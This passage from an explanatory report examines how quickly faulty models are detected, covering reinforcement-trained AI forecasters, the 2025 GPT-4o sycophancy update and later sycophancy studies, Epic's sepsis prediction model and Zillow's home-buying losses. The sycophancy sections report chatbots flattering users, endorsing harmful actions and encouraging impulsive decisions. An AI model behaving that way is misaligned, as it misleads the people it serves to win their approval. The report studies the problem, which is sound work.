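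| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that the human and bot teams performed almost equally well. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers can train a model on forecasts without waiting if the questions have already resolved and the model doesn't know the answers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question and stated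 a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. A second experiment used about 100,000 questions, most of them generated automatically.

The results were tested on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups by probability.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
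| --- | --- | --- |
| Small open-weight model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Same model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Outcome feedback did not guarantee good calibration, though. When the model was trained with the standard form of group relative policy optimisation, the method described for programming, its forecasts became more extreme. It put 39 percent of them below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many at exactly 0 or 100 percent. For example, it gave a probability of zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

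The overconfidence came from a step that divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance, and half of the model's attempts say 90 percent while the other half say 100. If the event happens, the 100 percent forecasts beat the group's average reward by 0.005. If it doesn't, they fall short by 0.095. Weighted by how often each case occurs, their average advantage is 0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.095 = −0.005, so they should be discouraged. But the spread is also 0.005 in the first case and 0.095 in the second, so after the division these forecasts gain 1 nine times out of ten and lose 1 the tenth time, for an average of +0.8. Training then rewards false certainty even though the outcome data is sound. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8 percent.

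Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) separate bias from noise more clearly in a follow-up, *Future-as-Label*. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 5,120 questions that software had written from news articles. A second model, with access to later news, looked up what had happened. The researchers then tested the trained model on 293 questions people had written for Metaculus.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
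| --- | --- | --- |
| One forecast, before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Median of seven forecasts, before training | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| One forecast from a model seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| One forecast, after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Before training, the model was hardly better than someone who always says 50 percent, and its stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by 20 percentage points. Taking the median of seven attempts removed some noise but slightly increased the calibration error. Training the model on outcomes halved this error.

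In the third study from this group, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of a larger model on 7,076 questions, using a different proper scoring rule for each version. On 965 new questions, the Brier score fell from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. To find out what kind of error shrank, they used a statistical model to split each improvement into less bias, less noise and better use of information. Less bias contributed most in all five versions, although in one it contributed barely more than better use of information.

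Some of that gain may be specific to these questions. Only 27 percent of the training questions and 28.5 percent of the test questions resolved yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. They may partly have learned that most questions of this kind resolve no, which would improve forecasts on similar questions but cause errors on a set where most answers were yes. All three studies also come from Lightning Rod Labs, a company with its own software for producing such training data, so independent replications would be valuable.

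### Biases in opposite directions

AI forecasters have different biases, and a single model's bias can vary with the type of question. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) found models too confident that events would happen, and using the same formula to pull back their forecasts improved every method it tested. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) became more accurate when its developers pushed its forecasts away from 50 percent, which suggests that it had been too cautious. The model in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on economic statistics.

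Developers can correct such errors without retraining the model. In a method called Platt scaling, they convert each probability to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), multiply by a number *a*, add a number *b* and convert back. They choose *a* and *b* to fit the outcomes of questions that have already resolved. For one set of questions in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, the best values were *a* = 0.562 and *b* = −0.508. These values change a forecast of 80 percent to 57 percent and a forecast of 20 percent to 22 percent, so the correction is much larger for confident yes answers than for confident no answers.

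This correction requires estimating only two numbers, so it needs relatively few outcomes. But the best values were substantially different for a second set of questions, so a correction that suits one kind of question may worsen forecasts on another. A developer needs resolved questions of the kind the correction will be applied to, and some subjects may have few.

Good calibration overall can also hide a bias in one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms where people pool their forecasts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but those in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased, even though the questions had set dates and clear answers.

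In *OptimismBench* (2026), all 16 models correctly repeated the probability of an event when a scenario stated it. When they had to infer the probability, 14 leaned towards optimism and two towards pessimism. This suggests that the bias arises when models estimate probabilities themselves, as they must in forecasting.

### Leaked answers

Tests on past questions can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that the answer may be in the model's training data. A search tool may also return a misdated article that contains the answer. The selection of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose someone collects resolved questions in June, including one about whether a minister will resign before December. The answer must be yes, because the question could only have resolved early if the minister resigned.

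Turtel and colleagues took precautions against the last two problems in their 2025 test. They kept only questions whose scheduled closing dates had passed, used another AI model to look for headlines that revealed the future, and made every test forecast later than the last training outcome. For *Future-as-Label*, they trained only on events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training text ends. Such precautions are hard to get completely right. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that some claims that AI matches top forecasters rest on past questions, and that live tests have not reliably reproduced them. The recent live results from Metaculus are therefore more convincing than any result on past questions.

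The 2025 model also began to memorise outcomes when it was trained on the same questions again, so the researchers showed it each question only once. Further training in forecasting therefore needs new questions, and their answers become available only as events happen.

Developers can avoid leaks by training on live questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) does this, updating a model each day as events resolve. Over eight days, the model's forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions generally became more accurate. But a model trained this way gets feedback on its forecasts about next week long before it gets feedback on its forecasts about next year.

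### From ninety days to ten years

The questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* looked 7 to 90 days ahead, and those in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved within about five months. Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that tournament questions like these are short-term by definition, which limits the conclusions anyone can draw. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its point is correct.

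Historical records cannot easily supply the missing feedback on long-range forecasts. Hiding later news from a model works only for events after its knowledge cutoff, because anything earlier may already be in its parameters. A model whose training text ends in January 2026 can practise on questions about that spring, but not on a ten-year question from 2010, because its training text covers 2020. Ten-year questions asked after the cutoff will not resolve until 2036 or later. The longest usable question is therefore about as long as the time since the cutoff, unless developers use a model trained entirely on old text.

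A ten-year question put to a model today will resolve long after the model has gone out of use. GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). By the following spring, nearly all of the leading bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey were using GPT-5.4. An answer in 2035 would come too late to correct GPT-4.5, though it could still help if later models had inherited its mistakes.

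Whether skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones is a version of the disagreement between Ngo and Christiano. Some of it should, because weighing evidence, looking up how often similar things have happened and avoiding false certainty are useful at any range. Other habits could do harm. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for a tournament in which 67 percent of yes-or-no questions resolved no. But an event with a 2 percent chance of happening each month has a 6 percent chance of happening within three months and a 91 percent chance within ten years. A model that had learned to favour "no" from short-term questions could be badly wrong about the ten-year one, and nobody could detect the mistake from its short-term results.

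No current language model has existed long enough for a ten-year forecast to resolve, so the direct evidence comes from people. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions were about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

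*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' lead grew as the horizon lengthened. Scores on the border questions were lower, at 0.86, even though those questions looked only five years ahead. This suggests that a forecast's difficulty depends on the subject as well as the horizon. Most countries never come close to building a nuclear weapon, and those that might are fairly easy to name. The results are very good compared with Tetlock's earlier finding that specialists did no better than newspaper readers. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* attributes the high scores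 to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

These results are encouraging about long-range knowledge but are weak evidence about long-range bias, because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. A forecaster who tripled every risk, from 1 percent to 3 and from 10 percent to 30, would get the same score. There are also fewer independent outcomes over 25 years than there are questions, because a single upheaval, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, can settle many border questions at once.

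Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many older forecasts were too vague to score. Even a precisely worded forecast can become impossible to score if the government agency that measures the outcome stops doing so reliably before the forecast comes due.

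## Chatbot flattery and hospital sepsis alerts: how far errors spread before they are found

A forecaster's mistake is discovered when the question resolves, because someone has recorded the forecast and checks it. Few AI systems are checked this way, so an outcome may come quickly but take years to reach anyone who can change the model. The delay that matters is detection latency, the time from a faulty model's first harmful use until someone who can correct it learns of the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI took about three days to recognise that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. A model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, was in use for more than two years before researchers published evidence that it worked poorly, even though most patients who develop sepsis in hospital do so within a day or two of arriving.

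### An update that users liked

When OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models, it scores their answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. Other changes affected the model's memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The thumbs-up data probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Besides praising users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their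 anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

An invented example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20 percent of the reward and the main signal the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training reinforces flattery even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

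A thumbs-up is useful feedback in that it arrives within seconds and applies to a particular answer, but it measures the user's approval rather than the answer's accuracy. Someone whom ChatGPT has encouraged to quit a job can press the button long before finding out whether quitting was wise. Quick feedback therefore helped cause the chatbot's flattery.

In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users come to regret bad advice, but it would do little when they never discover the advice was bad, because they would remain satisfied.

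The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. Because it also relied on user approval, it was unlikely to expose a fault in the approval signal. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

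Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable results from automated evaluations and A/B tests and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting these results over the testers, though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how strong a warning this was.

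OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback, which had helped to produce the error, also helped to reveal it. The difference may be that an A/B test mostly records average reactions, while a full release lets a very large number of people notice the worst answers and complain.

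### Flattery too mild to withdraw

Chatbots continued to flatter users after the unusually flattering model was withdrawn. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51 percent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 percent of the harmful actions in another set of messages, which included actions such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

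A forum's verdict does not prove that someone was wrong, and choosing only posts with that verdict means that any disagreement with it will look like flattery. But the experiments with people do not depend on the forum alone. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering model became about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again, so a company that learned from their ratings would train its next model to flatter.

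Sycophancy seems to persist in newer models. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), writing in Russian for *TechInsider*, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever cite nonexistent papers, but sycophancy is one of three weaknesses that have grown worse. We would expect this difference if the speed of outcome feedback affects which biases get corrected, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists, while a user who receives unearned praise may never find out that it was unearned. However, two weaknesses are too few to establish the pattern.

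Measured rates of sycophancy also depend on how users word their prompts. *SyPS* (2026) presented models with the same social situation in different wordings and found that signs of emotional pressure or a wish for validation tended to increase sycophancy. A test that uses only neutral wording may therefore underestimate how much flattery upset users receive.

User ratings are only part of the cause, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. The models learned to imitate example conversations before they were trained on preferences between answers. On each of three benchmarks, at least 92 percent of the sycophancy measured after preference training was already present before it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of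 nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

These results suggest that a thumbs-up signal amplifies a tendency to flatter that models have already learned from their training examples. They cannot show that the signal is harmless, because none of the three models learned from the live reactions of hundreds of millions of people. After two of the models were trained further on verifiable rewards, their sycophancy rose in five of six comparisons, mostly by small amounts. Rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems do not specifically discourage flattery.

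### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems sells software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. An early warning could be valuable because studies have associated each hour of delay in treating sepsis with a 4 percent increase in mortality.

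Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model by the time outside researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC, a measure of how well its scores ranked patients by risk of sepsis, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

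At the threshold the hospitals used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18 percent of the total, but only about 12 percent of those involved sepsis. The correct alerts often added little, because only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to investigate about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find one such patient.

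### Why prompt outcomes did not expose the fault

A large hospital could have detected the problem with a few weeks of data. With 2,552 cases, the margin of error on the Michigan AUC was about ±0.01. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so 100 cases would have given about ±0.05, small enough to distinguish 0.63 from 0.76. Michigan had about eight cases a day and would have reached 100 in less than two weeks. A small hospital with one case a week would have needed about two years, so it depended on someone combining its results with other hospitals' results.

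Hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, according to research cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A doctor on a ward learns what happened to each patient, but measuring a model's overall accuracy requires matching thousands of scores with outcomes, including those of patients who never triggered an alert.

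Independent researchers could not easily do the matching either. The model was proprietary, and a realistic test required access to a hospital that ran Epic's software and to its patients' records. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the Michigan study, called for more regulatory oversight and for open-source models that outsiders could easily test. A test at one hospital is also a poor guide to how the model performs at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that external evaluations of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

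Researchers and Epic disagreed about which patients had sepsis. Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. In Singh's view, the model had therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, when they recognised them, though clinicians also miss cases. Epic objected that the Michigan study used a different definition and did not calibrate the model for local patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition, but considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical use.

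The choice of sepsis definition makes a large difference. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) later applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They counted 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases, depending on the definition, and Epic's second model had an AUC of 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94 respectively. The outcomes arrived quickly enough, but they were less clear than a failed software test.

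Treatment made the outcomes even harder to interpret. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them. If the patient later met the formal criteria for sepsis, the records would show a successful prediction. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan.

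| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria were met and before staff ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of these hospitalisations, so by the strictest test an alert gave no information about whether a patient would develop it. A hospital that looked at all the scores would have concluded that the model worked well. Part of the drop in accuracy arose because less is known about a patient early in a stay. A simple model that ignored doctors' orders also got worse, falling from 0.60 to 0.51. But Epic's model lost more accuracy, which suggests that it was relying on what clinicians already suspected.

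### How uses accumulate before detection

The cost of slow detection depends on how fast a product spreads. Suppose people use a faulty model *r* times a day at first, and daily use doubles every *d* days. On day *t* they use it *r* × 2^(*t*/*d*) times. Adding up all the days until someone detects the fault on day *L* gives approximately

total uses = *r* × (*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*L*/*d*) − 1)

The table applies this to a product that starts with 1,000 uses a day.

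| Day of detection | Total uses if daily use stays constant | Total uses if daily use doubles every 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7,000 | 7,200 |
| 90 | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| 360 | 360,000 | 1.9 million |
| 720 | 720,000 | 33 million |

Growth in use hardly affects the total number of uses if the fault is found in a week. If detection takes two years, the total is 46 times what it would have been without growth, and finding the fault 90 days sooner would have prevented half of those uses. Multiplying the total by the share of uses in which the fault appears gives an estimate of the number of wrong answers. The harm depends on what people do with those answers. For example, clinicians recognised many of the sepsis cases that Epic's model missed.

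No product's use keeps doubling for long. At the same rate, the product in the table would have more than a billion uses a day after five years. Growth slows as a product runs out of new customers, and the number of hospitals is limited. If use levelled off at 16,000 a day after 360 days, the total by day 720 would be about 7.7 million instead of 33 million. After day 360, each day's delay in finding an error would still add 16,000 uses to the total, but that daily number would no longer grow.

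The formula also assumes that a product starts small, but OpenAI put the GPT-4o update into a product that already had 500 million weekly users. If each of them had sent just one message that week, about 200 million messages would have gone through ChatGPT in three days. Quick detection cannot prevent wide exposure when a company updates a product for everyone at once. Releasing an update gradually keeps *r* small while people look for faults, but it limits the damage only if the company measures the right thing in the early stages. OpenAI said it planned to add an optional early testing phase for some updates, but its A/B test had already been a small release and had missed the problem.

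For the sepsis model, even the date of detection is uncertain. Michigan's hospitals were calculating its scores by October 2018, and the critical study appeared 32 months later, in June 2021. But Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun developing a new model in February 2021, and described the change as an ordinary improvement. Epic may therefore have known about some of the weaknesses before the study came out. Epic, the only company that could rebuild the model, also disputed the study's findings.

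### Detection without repair

Epic released the second version in 2022. The original applied the same formula and weights at every hospital. The new version combines many decision trees and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Each hospital can also train it on its own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For the second comparison below, they set each version's threshold to flag 60 percent of sepsis cases.

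| Measure | Original model | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better in all four systems, but most of its alerts were still false alarms. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. The comparison also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without the result of a routine blood count, because the new model's scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases.

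Treatment could have distorted these results as well. Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if staff have taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help create the outcome it predicted, and a patient whom nobody treats is not counted. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which makes a large distortion less likely.

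Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version silently, so that clinicians never saw its scores. Its AUC on the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.89. The AUC was no lower when they counted only scores from before staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The new model seems to give some real warning, unlike the original in the Michigan study, though less than one would expect from an AUC of 0.89. Neither evaluation could show whether the alerts save lives, which would take a planned trial.

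Many hospitals kept the old model. Epic reported in May 2025 that 125 health care organisations were running the original and 78 the second version, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. This was four years after the Michigan study and about three years after Epic released a replacement.

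OpenAI could restore an earlier model for all its users in about a day because it ran every copy itself. Replacing the sepsis model takes work at each health system. Dutta's team had to match the model's inputs to their own records and train it on about 250,000 past hospital visits before they could begin testing. In the example where use levels off at 16,000 a day, if customers switched at a steady pace over four years, the old model would be used about 12 million times after the error was detected, compared with 7.7 million times before.

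## Home buying at Zillow: whether markets remove firms that rely on a faulty model

Hospitals could keep Epic's original sepsis model for years partly because its errors rarely showed up in their accounts. The American property website Zillow had a stronger reason to notice mistakes, because it bought houses at prices that depended on a model and lost money when it paid too much. Economists have long argued that competition removes firms with bad decision rules through such losses, even if nobody at those firms works out what went wrong. If the argument holds for AI, faulty models should disappear along with the firms that rely on them.

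### How Zillow learned what a house was worth

Zillow launched its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, in April 2018. It bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and tried to resell them at a small profit. Investors who later sued the company said that an algorithm and a team of pricing analysts set the offers together, according to a court order reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026). On a Zillow Group (2021) earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the plan depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The company aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

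The outcome feedback was therefore slow but good in other ways. A sale price is a clear number, and Zillow saw it directly. The company could also learn from homes it had not bought, because its valuation software used public sales records.

Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2021, states that half of the website's valuations of homes that were not on the market were within 7.26 percent of the sale price. Errors of that size are large compared with a two-point target, but if they were independent, they would nearly cancel out across thousands of purchases. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021), and the average error across that many would be only about 0.1 percent. The danger was an error that affected every home at once, such as a wrong forecast of the whole market's direction.

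Thousands of sales in one quarter provide little evidence about that kind of error, because they all test nearly the same market forecast. Zillow Offers had operated for only about fourteen quarters, and it had stopped buying for part of 2020 because of the pandemic. It also bought homes faster than it could learn from selling them, with 9,680 bought and 3,032 sold in one quarter. Zillow Group's *Exhibit 99.2*, filed with its quarterly results, shows that its inventory grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later. By then, each percentage point of error in the price forecast amounted to about $38 million.

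### The write-down and the closure

Zillow could record a loss on homes before selling them. At the end of each quarter, it compared what its unsold homes had cost with what it expected to get for them, and wrote off any shortfall. The expected price was a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of the actual outcome.

On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million on its unsold homes, or roughly 7.5 percent of what they had cost. It also said it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The Homes segment, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers, lost $881 million before tax that year.

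The surrogate was itself inaccurate. Zillow expected a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, but its write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million, much less than the earlier losses and this forecast together implied. Zillow Group (2022) told shareholders that the homes had sold faster and on better terms than it had projected.

### Four explanations for the losses

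Barton blamed price forecasting. Zillow had gone from an average profit of 5.76 percent per home in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth. He said the forecasts had been wrong "in both directions", by much more than the company had thought possible. If so, the errors might have averaged out over many years, but a firm that borrows billions of dollars to buy houses may not last long enough to benefit. Barton considered blaming extraordinary events, adjusting the models and carrying on, but decided it would be naive to assume such events wouldn't happen again.

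The investors who sued alleged something closer to deliberate overbidding. They said Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up, with managers raising the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 percent. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. In Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the company's lawyers wrote instead that Zillow had raised its offers to keep up with rapidly rising prices, and that the adjustments overshot when the market slowed in the summer of 2021.

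In both accounts, Zillow adjusted its offers upwards, and the accounts differ mainly over why. The largest alleged increase is close to the size of the write-down, so the average increase probably explains only part of the loss. A court may never decide why Zillow raised its offers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*), and three weeks later Zillow agreed to settle, subject to a judge's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

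When Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October 2021, it first blamed a labour shortage and a backlog of renovations. The shortage was real, although the investors alleged that Zillow had made it worse by cutting contractors' pay and giving them less work. Delays raise the cost of holding a house and force the buyer to forecast further ahead. But they do not explain why Zillow paid more for houses than it expected to recover, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) noted that overpayment soon emerged as the larger problem.

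The housing market also slowed. Sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 were 48 percent higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but annual sales growth later fell to about 3 percent, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021). Zillow's competitors faced the same market, but at least one of them, the property website Redfin, began lowering its offers in March because it expected price rises to slow that summer, according to its chief executive (RealTrends, 2021). Redfin's home-buying division roughly broke even in the quarter when Zillow took its write-down, though it sold only 388 homes.

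Most plausibly, all three causes contributed. The forecasts failed when the market slowed, managers' upward adjustments increased the overpayment, and the backlog left Zillow holding more houses for longer. Retraining the model would not have been a full correction, because it would not have stopped managers from raising its offers.

### What happened to the competitors

The firms that outlasted Zillow Offers have struggled, although they should have prospered if the market had selected for good pricing. Redfin closed its own home-buying business in 2022. Opendoor, the largest of these firms, was still buying homes in November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies Surges 13% in After-Hours Trading to $1.46* (2026). But its revenue had fallen 43.7 percent in a year and it was losing money, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates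 In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026). Offerpad, a smaller rival, completed only 324 transactions in the third quarter of 2026. It bought fewer homes after mortgage rates rose quickly, according to Johansen's *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026).

Their survival is weak evidence that they priced homes better than Zillow did, because a company whose whole business is buying homes has more reason to endure a bad year than one with a profitable website to fall back on. Zillow Group survived too. Its internet business, which mainly sells advertising and services to estate agents, earned $545 million before tax in 2021 and absorbed much of the loss. Zillow stopped using a bad rule because its managers read the accounts and closed a division, which took weeks instead of years, and not because competition bankrupted the firm.

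### The argument from competition

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that uncertainty often prevents firms from knowing which decision will maximise profit, but those that happen to make profits survive and those that make losses disappear. He compared them to travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer can predict which road will still have traffic, even though none of the travellers planned well.

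Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that businesspeople need not do the calculations, because a firm that behaves very differently from a profit-maximising one will lose resources and can continue only with outside support. Zillow Offers had such support from Zillow's other businesses.

Gary Becker applied the idea to racial discrimination in 1957. An employer who prefers white workers pays for that preference in either higher wages or lost profit. Kenneth Arrow later concluded that only the least discriminatory firms would survive in the long run. Becker's argument is relevant to biased models because it implies that competition will remove a bias without anyone having to detect it.

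Sidney Winter, an economist who studied how firms evolve, objected in 1964 that this reasoning leaves out most of the mechanism. Markets reward results, and good results spread a good rule only if the firm keeps using it and expands. If a firm succeeds by luck or changes its methods every year, its success doesn't spread a good rule. Success also shows only that a rule worked in the conditions the firm has faced. A pricing model that works while prices are rising can help a company grow for years before the first downturn tests it.

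Selection therefore needs several things at once.

| What selection needs | Why | Home buying in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that differ | If every firm makes the same mistake, none falls behind | Redfin lowered its offers months before Zillow stopped buying |
| Costs that reach profits | A firm does not shrink because of losses that other people bear | Zillow paid for its own overbidding |
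| Rules that stay stable | This year's profit is evidence about the rule that produced it | Zillow changed how it set prices during the year |
| Real competition | A protected firm can afford its mistakes | Owners could sell elsewhere, and about 90 percent of serious enquirers did not sell to Zillow |

Even when all four are present, selection can at first favour the firm with the faulty model. The buyer that overestimates house prices buys the most houses, so its share of purchases rises until its losses appear.

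### How long selection takes

Suppose that firms using a faulty rule grow more slowly than their competitors by a rate *s* each year. The ratio of the faulty group's size to the sound group's size, which is the odds that a randomly chosen dollar of business belongs to a faulty firm, then changes as follows:

odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^(−*st*)

If the faulty firms start with half the market, the ratio of their share to the other firms' share is 1. When they have a tenth of the market, the ratio is 1/9. That decline takes ln 9 / *s* years, or about 2.2 / *s*.

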